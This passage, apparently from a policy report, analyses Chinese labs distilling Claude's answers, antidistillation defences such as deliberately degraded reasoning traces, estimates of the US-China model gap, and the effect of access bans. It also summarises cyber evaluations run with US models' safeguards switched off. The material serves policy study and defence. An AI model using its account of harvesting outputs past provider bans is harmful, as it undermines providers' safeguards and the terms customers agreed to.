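| One step of a coding task with 40 steps | 3,750 records | 3,700 in *SWE-Next*; 1,800 in *From Patches to Trajectories* |
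| A new problem for reinforcement learning | 150,000 problems | About 146,000 in R1's training |
| One of four judgements on a pair of answers | 37,500 pairs | 66,000 pairs for R1's model of helpfulness |
| A grade during live reinforcement learning | 293 training steps | 10,400 steps for R1-Zero |

The 150,000 exchanges could have replaced all the problems R1 practised on, but if DeepSeek had used them to grade answers during training, they would have run out before R1-Zero's training was 3 per cent complete. Anthropic says DeepSeek spread its requests over several uses, so each use got only part of the total. Some of the answers were surely also too poor to keep.

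None of this shows that the exchanges improved a DeepSeek model. The Qwen model in *s1* and the base model behind R1 had not yet learned to reason at length, and a first set of examples helps such models most. By February 2026 DeepSeek had been training reasoning models for over a year. Another thousand mathematics traces would probably have taught them little, though a thousand records of a skill they lacked might have taught them a lot. To find out, DeepSeek would have to train two copies of a model, one with Claude's data and one without, and compare them. The effect of the 12.1 million exchanges Anthropic later counted in 14 days of July is also uncertain, although too little data is no longer a reason to expect a small effect.

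### What a lab has to supply itself

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. The models repeated themselves as their answers got longer, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The method worked once DeepSeek moved to base models with 32 billion or more parameters. A lab can't get a base model through Claude's API, because building one takes trillions of tokens of ordinary text and the chips to process them.

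A lab also needs chips after that. According to the R1 paper, post-training took 147,000 hours of chip time, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Producing the fine-tuning examples took only 5,000 of those hours, or $10,000, and almost all the rest went to training R1-Zero and R1. Buying a set of the same length from GPT-4o would have cost about $43,000 at its late-2024 list price. So a lab that already has a good model can produce the same volume itself for less, and the reason to buy a rival's answers is their quality.

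Interconnects explains that the larger bill is hard to avoid because in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, and Claude's attempts can't replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing. Labs have also put a growing share of their effort into this stage, so Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important to the final model.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that a complete cut-off would not greatly hamper Chinese labs. According to the post, distilled text gives a model a starting point, but the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning. The hard problems at that stage are building varied practice environments, stopping the model from cheating in them, and dealing with unreliable scoring. A lab without distilled text could get started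 by sampling many answers from its own model and training on the best ones, though this would take some extra computing. It could also pay experts for worked solutions, as US labs do through firms such as Scale and Mercor, and China has plenty of experts. Zyphra itself distils other companies' models, so the author has first-hand knowledge of the practice and some interest in defending it.

Anthropic disagrees, saying the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Neither Anthropic nor the Zyphra post offers an experiment in support. The R1 paper has some evidence for both views. R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked examples, which supports the Zyphra researcher, but a distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the same base model trained without distillation by 25 points.

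Lambert's view falls between the two and seems the most plausible. A lab gains most from distillation when it is new to a field in which the US labs are far ahead. Lambert's example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics. The lab still needs a great deal of filtering, further data and reinforcement learning to get from a first set of distilled answers to a competitive model. Distillation itself also takes skill, because researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student model worse.

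A lab that copies answers also does not get access to the research behind them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from the organisations with the most computing power. A lab can reproduce such an idea once it is public, as DeepSeek did with R1, but doing so takes engineers and chips.

### Making the answers less useful

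Closing accounts limits how many answers a lab can collect. A provider can also try to make each answer less useful as training data. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards to do this, and that they should not make Claude worse for legitimate customers, which is the harder condition to meet.

The simplest defence is to hide the reasoning or show only a summary, but honest users then can't see where an argument went wrong. Summaries may also offer little protection. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, a capable distiller can gain nearly as much from summaries as from full traces. They expect the same of any defence that reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. A provider could withhold more, for example by leaving steps out of a proof, but a mathematician who asked for the proof needs those steps too.

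Cutting reasoning off partway can hurt a student model more than removing it entirely. In the web-agent experiment, students trained on traces cut to 250 characters a block completed 26.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 33.6 per cent for those trained without any reasoning. But a distiller who noticed this would delete the truncated traces and get the 33.6 per cent.

Researchers have put more work into antidistillation sampling, which changes the reasoning as the model writes it. The provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the student and, at each step, favours tokens that are plausible but would make the stand-in learn badly. Ideally, the final answer stays correct and the trace only becomes less useful for training. In practice, readers can see the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows reasoning about an English question that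 switches into another language halfway through. Hartman, Choraria and Jayaraman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe broken syntax and repetition, and point out that a distiller can also detect such traces and filter them out or ask again. Stronger protection also tends to reduce the number of correct answers, according to *Answer-then-Edit* (2026).

Javaheri and colleagues tested how long the protection from antidistillation sampling lasts. They applied it at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent, so a teacher that normally solved 80 problems in 100 would solve 72, 56 and 11. Students trained on the altered traces did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings had almost caught up with a student trained on clean traces. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, and no customer would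 pay for a teacher that had lost most of its accuracy. The experiment used one well-known defence and a student with half a billion parameters, so a newer defence might do better. Hartman and colleagues report that theirs hinders students without hurting the teacher. But any serious lab would use reinforcement learning after distillation, and Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a defence after that step.

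Other methods try to hinder distillation while keeping reasoning traces useful to readers. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites traces so that they train a student less well, and human judges confirmed that the rewritten traces keep their information. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports a similar but weaker effect, found by accident. Two teachers had nearly the same accuracy, but one had learned to reason briefly, and its student scored 2 points lower. Many customers would welcome shorter reasoning, but a 2-point loss is a weak deterrent, and the second paper's distillation method relied on the teacher's token probabilities.

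Providers could also spoil only the answers they send to suspected distillers, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes such a defence, which distorts the style of the reasoning once the provider has judged a user illegitimate. Its usefulness depends on how accurate those judgements are. If 1,000 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belonged to distillers, and its detector caught 90 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other accounts, the provider would send spoiled answers to 900 distillers and 990 honest customers.

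Changing reasoning traces also doesn't stop labs from training on a model's grades, because a grade can be a single number. To make the grades useless for training, a provider would have to mark work wrongly, which would also mislead companies that use Claude to check their own work.

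## Measuring the gap between US and Chinese models

Distillation helps a lab most when its models are well behind the model it learns from, so how much a ban can hold back Chinese labs depends partly on how far they trail US labs. Estimates of the gap published during 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months. Some of that spread reflects real changes in the gap, since developers in both countries released several new models over the year. The rest comes from differences in what testers measured and how they converted scores into a time lag.

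### From test scores to months

A tester first has to combine the results of many tests into one score, as Epoch AI does with its Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The tester then usually finds when a US model first reached the Chinese model's score. If F(t) is the best US score on date t, and a Chinese model released on that date scores C, the lag is t − s, where s is the earliest date on which F(s) ≥ C. The gap in points is F(t) − C.

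Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the first US model to score above 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. Measured by release dates, K2.6 was therefore five months behind. It was also 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best US model on sale on 20 April, which scored 157.7.

A small change in K2.6's score can change the measured lag by months, because the best US score rises in steps. If K2.6 had scored 1.7 points lower, it would only have matched GPT-5, and the lag would have been over eight months. If it had scored 2 points higher, it would have passed Gemini 3 Pro. The first US model to match it would then have been GPT-5.2 from December, and the lag would have been just over four months. Epoch AI's error range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. Much of that error probably affects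 the US models' scores too, but an error of 2 points in the comparison is quite possible.

Some analysts use a trend line instead of release dates. A straight line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro reaches K2.6's score of 151.6 in late September 2025, which would put K2.6 nearly seven months behind, compared with five months using release dates.

### Seven months, four months or 8 points

Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January.

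The two averages differ mostly in the period they cover. The seven-month average goes back to 2023, while the four-month average covers only early 2026. The gap also changes a lot within a year. From July to December 2025, the best Chinese score stayed at about 145, while the best US score rose from about 147 to 154.

The choice of group could also matter, because "open-weight" includes American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and excludes closed Chinese models. It made no difference in April 2026, because Moonshot's open-weight K2.6 scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, at 150.2, and so led both the open-weight and the Chinese models. But if a Chinese lab keeps its best model closed, the open-weight measure will make China look further behind than it is.

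The four-month and 8-point gaps are harder to reconcile. The best US score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about 6.4 months (8 ÷ 15 × 12). Epoch AI compares 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Part of the explanation is that the lookup stops at the first US model above the Chinese one, however far above. Suppose the best US score jumps from 146 to 154 in January, and a Chinese model scores 147 in May. The Chinese model is four months behind by date and 7 points behind by score. At 15 points a year, US labs would normally take 5.6 months to gain 7 points. That is longer than four months because the annual rate spreads January's 8-point jump over more than half a year. The four-month figure measures the time since a US lab first offered a model at least as good, so it is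 the one needed to estimate when a US capability will become available in China.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the same lookup puts K2.6 five months behind and Moonshot's K2.5, from January, nearly six. Both lags are longer than the four-month average. Epoch AI may treat scores within the margin of error as equal, which would shorten the lag.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The largest official estimate of the gap comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5.

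CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam marking. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question, and sets the probability of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model therefore has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The method can place models on one scale even if they didn't all take the same tests.

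On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). If V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggest a much smaller gap. CAISI notes that on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek's technical report put the lag higher, at roughly three to six months.

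CAISI's scores show where the extra months come from. On six of the nine benchmarks, covering science, mathematics and a public software test, V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on average. It was 14 to 17 percentage points behind on the other three:

| Benchmark | Task | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% |
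| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 46% | 32% |

These three benchmarks make up half of the overall estimate, because CAISI weights its five domains equally. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cyber test, and PortBench is one of two software engineering tests. Someone who cared mainly about science questions could reasonably choose different weights and find a much smaller gap. CAISI also had to estimate V4 Pro's cyber score from a sample of the challenges.

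Another objection to CAISI's estimate is that the agency belongs to the department that runs the export controls, and a long Chinese lag makes the controls look effective. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, so CAISI's estimate deserves more weight as a measure of general ability.

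### Why private tests show a longer lag

Two of CAISI's benchmarks, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are not public. A lab can tune a model to a public test by training on similar questions, or accidentally train on the test questions themselves because they are on the web. V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on the public SWE-bench Verified but 44 per cent on PortBench.

That drop is weaker evidence of tuning than it looks, because OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini fell slightly further, from 73 to 41 per cent. Opus 4.6 fell from 79 to 60, and GPT-5.5 only from 81 to 78. PortBench may simply be a harder test that separates the strongest models from the rest. The mathematics benchmarks can't separate the models, since all four scored at least 90 per cent on each.

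An older evaluation also suggests that the secrecy of test questions isn't the only factor in the gap. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. It nearly equalled GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, with 89.3 per cent against 89.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40.0 against GPT-5's 73.5. Both tests are public, so Chinese models may be weaker at long tasks that need tools, whether or not their developers could have seen the questions.

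Occasionally a developer reports a lower score than an independent tester does. Moonshot, which launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, reported that the model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding and agent tasks. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, got 67.2 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

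### What a gap of 2.7 per cent means

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap between US and Chinese models "effectively closed". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that the best US model was only 2.7 per cent ahead as of March. Stanford based the percentage on ratings from people who compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The top US model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model had 1,464.

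These are Elo ratings, so a 39-point gap means that voters would be expected to prefer the US model's answer in about 56 per cent of comparisons, using the formula 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)). That is a small lead, but the 2.7 per cent figure doesn't measure it, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6 per cent, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4 per cent, but the US model's expected share of votes would stay the same.

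The votes also measure something different from Epoch AI's tests. If people mostly ask for things that two models both do well, such as writing a polite email, they will split their votes almost evenly even if one model is much better at research mathematics. This may be why Stanford found that US and Chinese models had swapped places at the top several times since early 2025, while Epoch AI found only US models at the frontier.

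Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, also expresses the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that its estimate was 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. China Daily reports that the figure fell to about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

If these are percentages of a test score, they at least come from a scale where zero means no correct answers, but they become misleading when scores are near the maximum. Suppose a US model gets 97 of 100 questions right and a Chinese model gets 94. The gap is about 3 per cent, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes. Converting that gap into months also requires knowing when a US model last scored 94.

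### Kimi K3 in July 2026

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, many observers thought China had nearly caught up. K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, putting it three points below Claude Fable 5 at about a fifth of the cost (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to within "weeks".

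Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding in June, and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst told clients that Moonshot's K3 showed this was "not a one-off", according to ChinaTechNews.

By the lookup method, K3's lag is the time since a US model first scored 57. That could be several months, even though K3 scored only slightly below a five-week-old model. A model can also trail by only three points on a broad index and still be much weaker in one area.

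A week after Kimi K3's launch, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI found that it was well behind the top US models in cyberattack ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent. The top US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

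The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable US models had completed it in six and seven.

This is strong evidence about hacking but weak evidence about general ability. The testers called the work preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. They had also switched off the US models' safeguards, so members of the public would have found the same models less helpful for an attack. The assessment covered only cyber tasks, so K3 got no general score to compare with V4 Pro's 800. K3 could well have been close to the US models at ordinary coding while being far behind at breaking into computers.

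### From September to December 2026

In October, Chinese experts were still describing a narrow gap. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, or about one model generation. His earlier figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's, which puts the largest gap since 2023 at 14 months. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, former head of a Chinese government research academy, called the basic capabilities broadly comparable but saw weaknesses in harder reasoning and tool use, as CAISI had. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes a four-month estimate to the software organisation Mozilla.

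By December, China looked much further behind on Artificial Analysis's index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 on 8 December and ranked twelfth, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all the top ten places. MiniMax-M4 was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, whereas the best Chinese model in January had been only 4 points behind.

Part of the growth in the gap from 4 points to 18 is due to a change Artificial Analysis made to its index in between. Moonshot's K3 scored 57 in July and its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 46 or 47 in the autumn, but the newer model is unlikely to be 10 points worse. According to Huxiu, version 5 of the index gives 60 per cent of the weight to non-public questions and 55 per cent to complex agent tasks. The two categories can overlap, so the larger gap on the new version can't be used to measure how much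 of the earlier closeness was due to tuning.

The most recent widening of the gap looks real. In just over a month, the best US score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. This is consistent with EconoTimes' figure of 11 to 12 points for K3.1 Pro, which predates the full effect of Fable 5.2's lead.

China's price advantage had also shrunk. In July, K3 cost about a fifth as much as Fable 5. In December, according to Huxiu, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

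The lag is steadier on cyber tests. In July AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar result for GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's cyber index.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) extends the comparison to December. On three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, four and a half months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and published its weights on 4 November. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July. AISI did not show that Mythos 5 was the first US model at that level, so the lag could be longer than four and a half months.

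The best US models had improved further by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than the one K3 attacked and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models, made by OpenAI, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, which is presumably the same one.

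The gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same. A model five months behind is 10 points behind if US models gain 2 points a month, and 20 points behind if they gain 4. Because the best US score rose 7 points in little more than a month, MiniMax-M4 could be 18 points behind without being much further behind in time than Chinese models were in the summer. Checking this would require knowing when a US model first scored 47 on the current version of the index.

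Ahmed (2026) made a more pessimistic forecast, also in late November, warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these estimates use public release dates, but a lab may have had a model for months before releasing it. Suppose a US lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese lab finishes an equally good one in August and releases it in September. The public lag is five months, from April to September, but the Chinese lab reached that level seven months after the US lab. The real lag is the public lag plus the US lab's delay between finishing and releasing its model, minus the Chinese lab's delay.

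Outsiders rarely know how long US or Chinese labs hold models before releasing them. US labs keep back some of their strongest systems. For example, Epoch AI's list includes an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematical research, which has no score. If US labs hold models back longer than Chinese labs do, public tests understate the lag. For a Chinese lab that relies on distillation, a US model's release date matters more than the date it was finished, because the lab can't collect answers from a model before customers have access to it.

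The comparison is also always with the best US lab, which many other American companies trail too. EconoTimes reported that Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, a measure launched in October. K3.1 Pro matched another US model in 93 days. Companies that face no access bans can therefore also lag by about six months.

### Estimates by date

Estimates in months, points and percentages are not interchangeable, and the cyber estimates cover only one skill.

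| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| March 2026 | Stanford, in China Daily | Top US and Chinese models, user votes | 39 Elo points, or 2.7% |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
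| April 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro and the frontier, five domains | About 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 months, or 8 points |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | Chinese and US models | 6% |
| July 2026 | Cross | K3 and Fable 5, earlier version of Artificial Analysis's index | 3 points |
| July 2026 | Shen | K3 and top US models, ExploitBench | 32.2% against 76.2% |
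| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| By September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight and US models | 4 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Chinese and US models | About 3% |
| October 2026 | Zhang Yaqin, in China Daily | Expert judgement | 2 to 3 months |
| October 2026 | EconoTimes | K3.1 Pro and an earlier US model, Progress Index | 93 days |
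| By November 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Forecast for Chinese models | Up to 9 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, cyber | About 4.5 months between releases |
| December 2026 | Huxiu | MiniMax-M4 and Fable 5.2, version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index | 18 points |

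## Separating the effect of the bans from other causes

The effect of the bans is Chinese labs' actual lag behind US labs minus the lag that would exist today if Chinese labs had kept open access to US models. Nobody can observe the second lag, so the size of the actual lag doesn't show by itself whether the bans work. Under open access, a lab in Beijing could buy Claude in its own name, but it would still have to accept the clause against training competing models, which binds every customer.

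The effect of the bans is easily confused with the value of distillation, which is a separate question. Suppose Chinese models are five months behind US models, would be four months behind with open access, and would be eight months behind if no US output reached Chinese labs. The bans have then added one month to the gap, while the output that still gets through saves the labs three. Proof that distillation is valuable would show that the three-month saving is real, but not whether the bans had added one month or none.

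Outsiders can't measure the value of distillation directly either. According to CNAS, they lack the Chinese labs' base models and data, and training a model twice, with and without the distilled answers, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even this experiment wouldn't measure the effect of the bans, because a lab with open access might collect more or better data than it can now. In *America First*, a 2026 essay on slowing AI development, mtslive asks for a regular estimate of how much of each non-US release derives from US models, but nobody publishes one.

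### What an effective ban should produce

If the bans worked well, Chinese labs would collect less output from the barred models, switch to providers that guard their models less closely, take longer to match each US release, and fall furthest behind in the skills where the barred models lead.

Anthropic counted more exchanges after its ownership rule took effect, but better detection could explain much of the increase, so the volume is more informative than the trend. In 14 days of July 2026, DeepSeek made 15 times as many exchanges with Claude as there were examples in R1's fine-tuning set. This was ten months after the rule took effect, so the ban was not keeping the volume too low to be useful to a lab.

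There is good evidence that some Chinese developers moved to a less guarded provider in 2024. Lu reports in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that on 25 June, the day many Chinese developers learned of OpenAI's block, Microsoft published a guide to moving from OpenAI's API to Azure. Some customers said they had used OpenAI's models on Azure to train their own, which Microsoft said broke its terms.

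DeepSeek's traced use of Claude grew about eightyfold between Anthropic's two disclosures, although OpenAI's lack of an ownership rule gave labs a reason to make a similar move from Claude to GPT after September 2025. A lab that wants the best coding model may put up with more trouble to get it. But without dated counts from OpenAI and Google, nobody can rule out that Chinese labs' use of GPT and Gemini grew even faster.

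The delays have become shorter. Moonshot's K2.5 was nearly six months behind in January 2026, and K2.6 was five months behind in April. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates a preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch AI's index for K3, released in July. That score falls between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which puts K3 about 4.4 months behind by release dates. The 90 per cent range, 153.9 to 158.2, is wide enough to change which US model K3 matches. The improvement from five months to 4.4 could therefore be noise, but there is no sign that the delays are growing.

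K3's pattern of skills also does not fit the prediction. Claude is strongest in agentic coding, and K3 came closest to the US frontier in coding. According to scaling01, K3 led a ranking for building web pages and matched Claude Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

Moonshot's strong coding results could mean that coding data leaked past the ban in bulk, or that the company put its effort into coding, which is easy to sell and which a computer can score during reinforcement learning. CNAS says both explanations predict the same test results. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that US models keep a clear lead on tests ranging from mathematics to coding and long agentic tasks. A lead that broad can't be attributed to a ban in particular, since labs short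 of chips would probably trail in all these areas too.

### Before and after three dates

The table compares the gap before and after the main tightenings. The first two rows measure it in points on Epoch AI's index, combining SCSP's approximate readings from a chart with later scores. The last row uses AISI's estimates of the lag in cyber skills, because no general index covers the periods before and after that tightening on the same scale.

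| Tightening | Before | After | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API block, July 2024 | 26 points, September 2023 | 3 points, January 2025 | Reasoning models arrived; Azure stayed open |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025 | About 5 points, September 2025 | 9 points, November 2025; about 5, July 2026 | Uneven timing of releases; delays to some US models |
| Anthropic's crackdown, June and July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, July 2026 | At least 4.5 months, December 2026 | New chip rule; rapid US progress |

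The gap between US and Chinese models narrowed by 23 points over the 16 months around OpenAI's July 2024 block, so the block didn't stop Chinese labs from catching up. It may not have changed their access much either, since VPNs, routing services and Azure remained available. Much of the narrowing came with DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning ability probably came more from reinforcement learning than from copied answers.

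The gap widened to 9 points in the two months after Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in September 2025, but the rule may not have been the cause. The best Chinese score had already stopped rising in July, and models released that autumn could have used data that labs had collected before the rule. By July 2026 the gap was back to about 5 points, with the rule still in force.

The gap depends on both US and Chinese progress, and a ban on Chinese labs should directly affect only Chinese progress. The best Chinese score rose slightly faster after the rule than before it. It went from about 139 in January 2025 to 145 at the time of the rule, or 0.8 points a month, and then to 155.5 by K3's release, or 1.0 points a month. Progress might have been faster still without the rule, but these scores are not evidence that it would have been.

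scaling01 noticed a similar change on Artificial Analysis's index, where Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. scaling01 was looking for the date when large-scale distillation began, and offers this as a weak clue. If the clue is right, large-scale distillation took off at about the time Anthropic tightened its ban. Other explanations include the relative ease of catching up, training aimed at well-known tests, and luck.

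Several restrictions came close together in mid-2026. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with curbs meant to keep Chinese labs out, but backed down within days after objections, the fiercest from Western researchers. The Commerce Department's order then took the model off the market for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Anthropic began closing accounts en masse around the end of June.

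The gap between the best US and Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis's index widened over little more than a month in the autumn, mostly because the US score jumped, which a ban can't have caused. A ban could be one reason the Chinese score rose by only 1 point, but a month is too short to tell a slowdown from an ordinary wait between releases.

### Why three dates are too few

A rough calculation suggests that measuring a ban's effect reliably would take dozens of releases. Suppose a ban adds one month to the measured lag of Chinese releases, and the lag varies from one release to the next with a standard deviation of two months. With five releases before the ban and five after, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 1.3 months, which is larger than the effect. An analyst would need 32 releases on each side for the effect to be twice the standard error. The chips,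 training methods and tests would all change in the time it took to collect that many.

It is also unclear when the ownership rule took effect in practice. Ant and ByteDance staff were still using Claude in 2026, and Anthropic tightened enforcement that summer. If an analyst dates the ban from September 2025, the gap widened and then closed again, while a start date of July 2026 leaves only a few months of later releases to study. An analyst who chose the date after seeing the scores could support almost any conclusion.

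Training adds another delay. A lab that lost access in July might still have a large store of answers to train on, so the loss might not show until the model after next.

The best solution would be to compare Chinese labs with labs that trail the frontier but face no access ban. Amazon is one candidate, since its Ergo model took about six months to match Fable 5. If the Chinese labs' lag grew after the ban was tightened while Amazon's stayed the same, the ban would be a more likely cause. However, Amazon can buy chips that Chinese labs can't, so a change in the chip rules would confound the comparison.

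### Chips, smuggled and rented

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The American part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning staff, and the use of US models as tools. An access ban acts mainly on distillation and on the use of models as tools.

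Computing power is probably the largest of the other causes. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cites estimates that four US technology giants made at least $350 billion in capital spending in 2025, while China's main cloud providers made under $40 billion. A Bank of America estimate put China's total at up to $98 billion, which would lower the US-to-China ratio from nearly nine to under four.

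The shortage continued in 2026. Egypt Independent quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, as saying that Chinese developers "can't get the volume". Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July because it lacked computing power, according to *US-Chinese AI model*, the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of a South China Morning Post article.

US rules are only part of the reason Chinese firms lack advanced chips. In January the Trump administration made it easier for them to buy Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that Nvidia had sold none to China by 22 April because Beijing wouldn't let companies buy them. If Chinese models fell behind as a result, that would be due to China's own industrial policy.

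Chinese labs also get around the chip rules. A senior US official said in February that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, according to Just Security. Chinese labs have also rented US chips through cloud companies in third countries and carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. The extra computing power would narrow the capability gap even if no lab distilled anything. It could also make an access ban look weaker than it is, because a lab that lost access to Claude might make up some of the loss with more chips.

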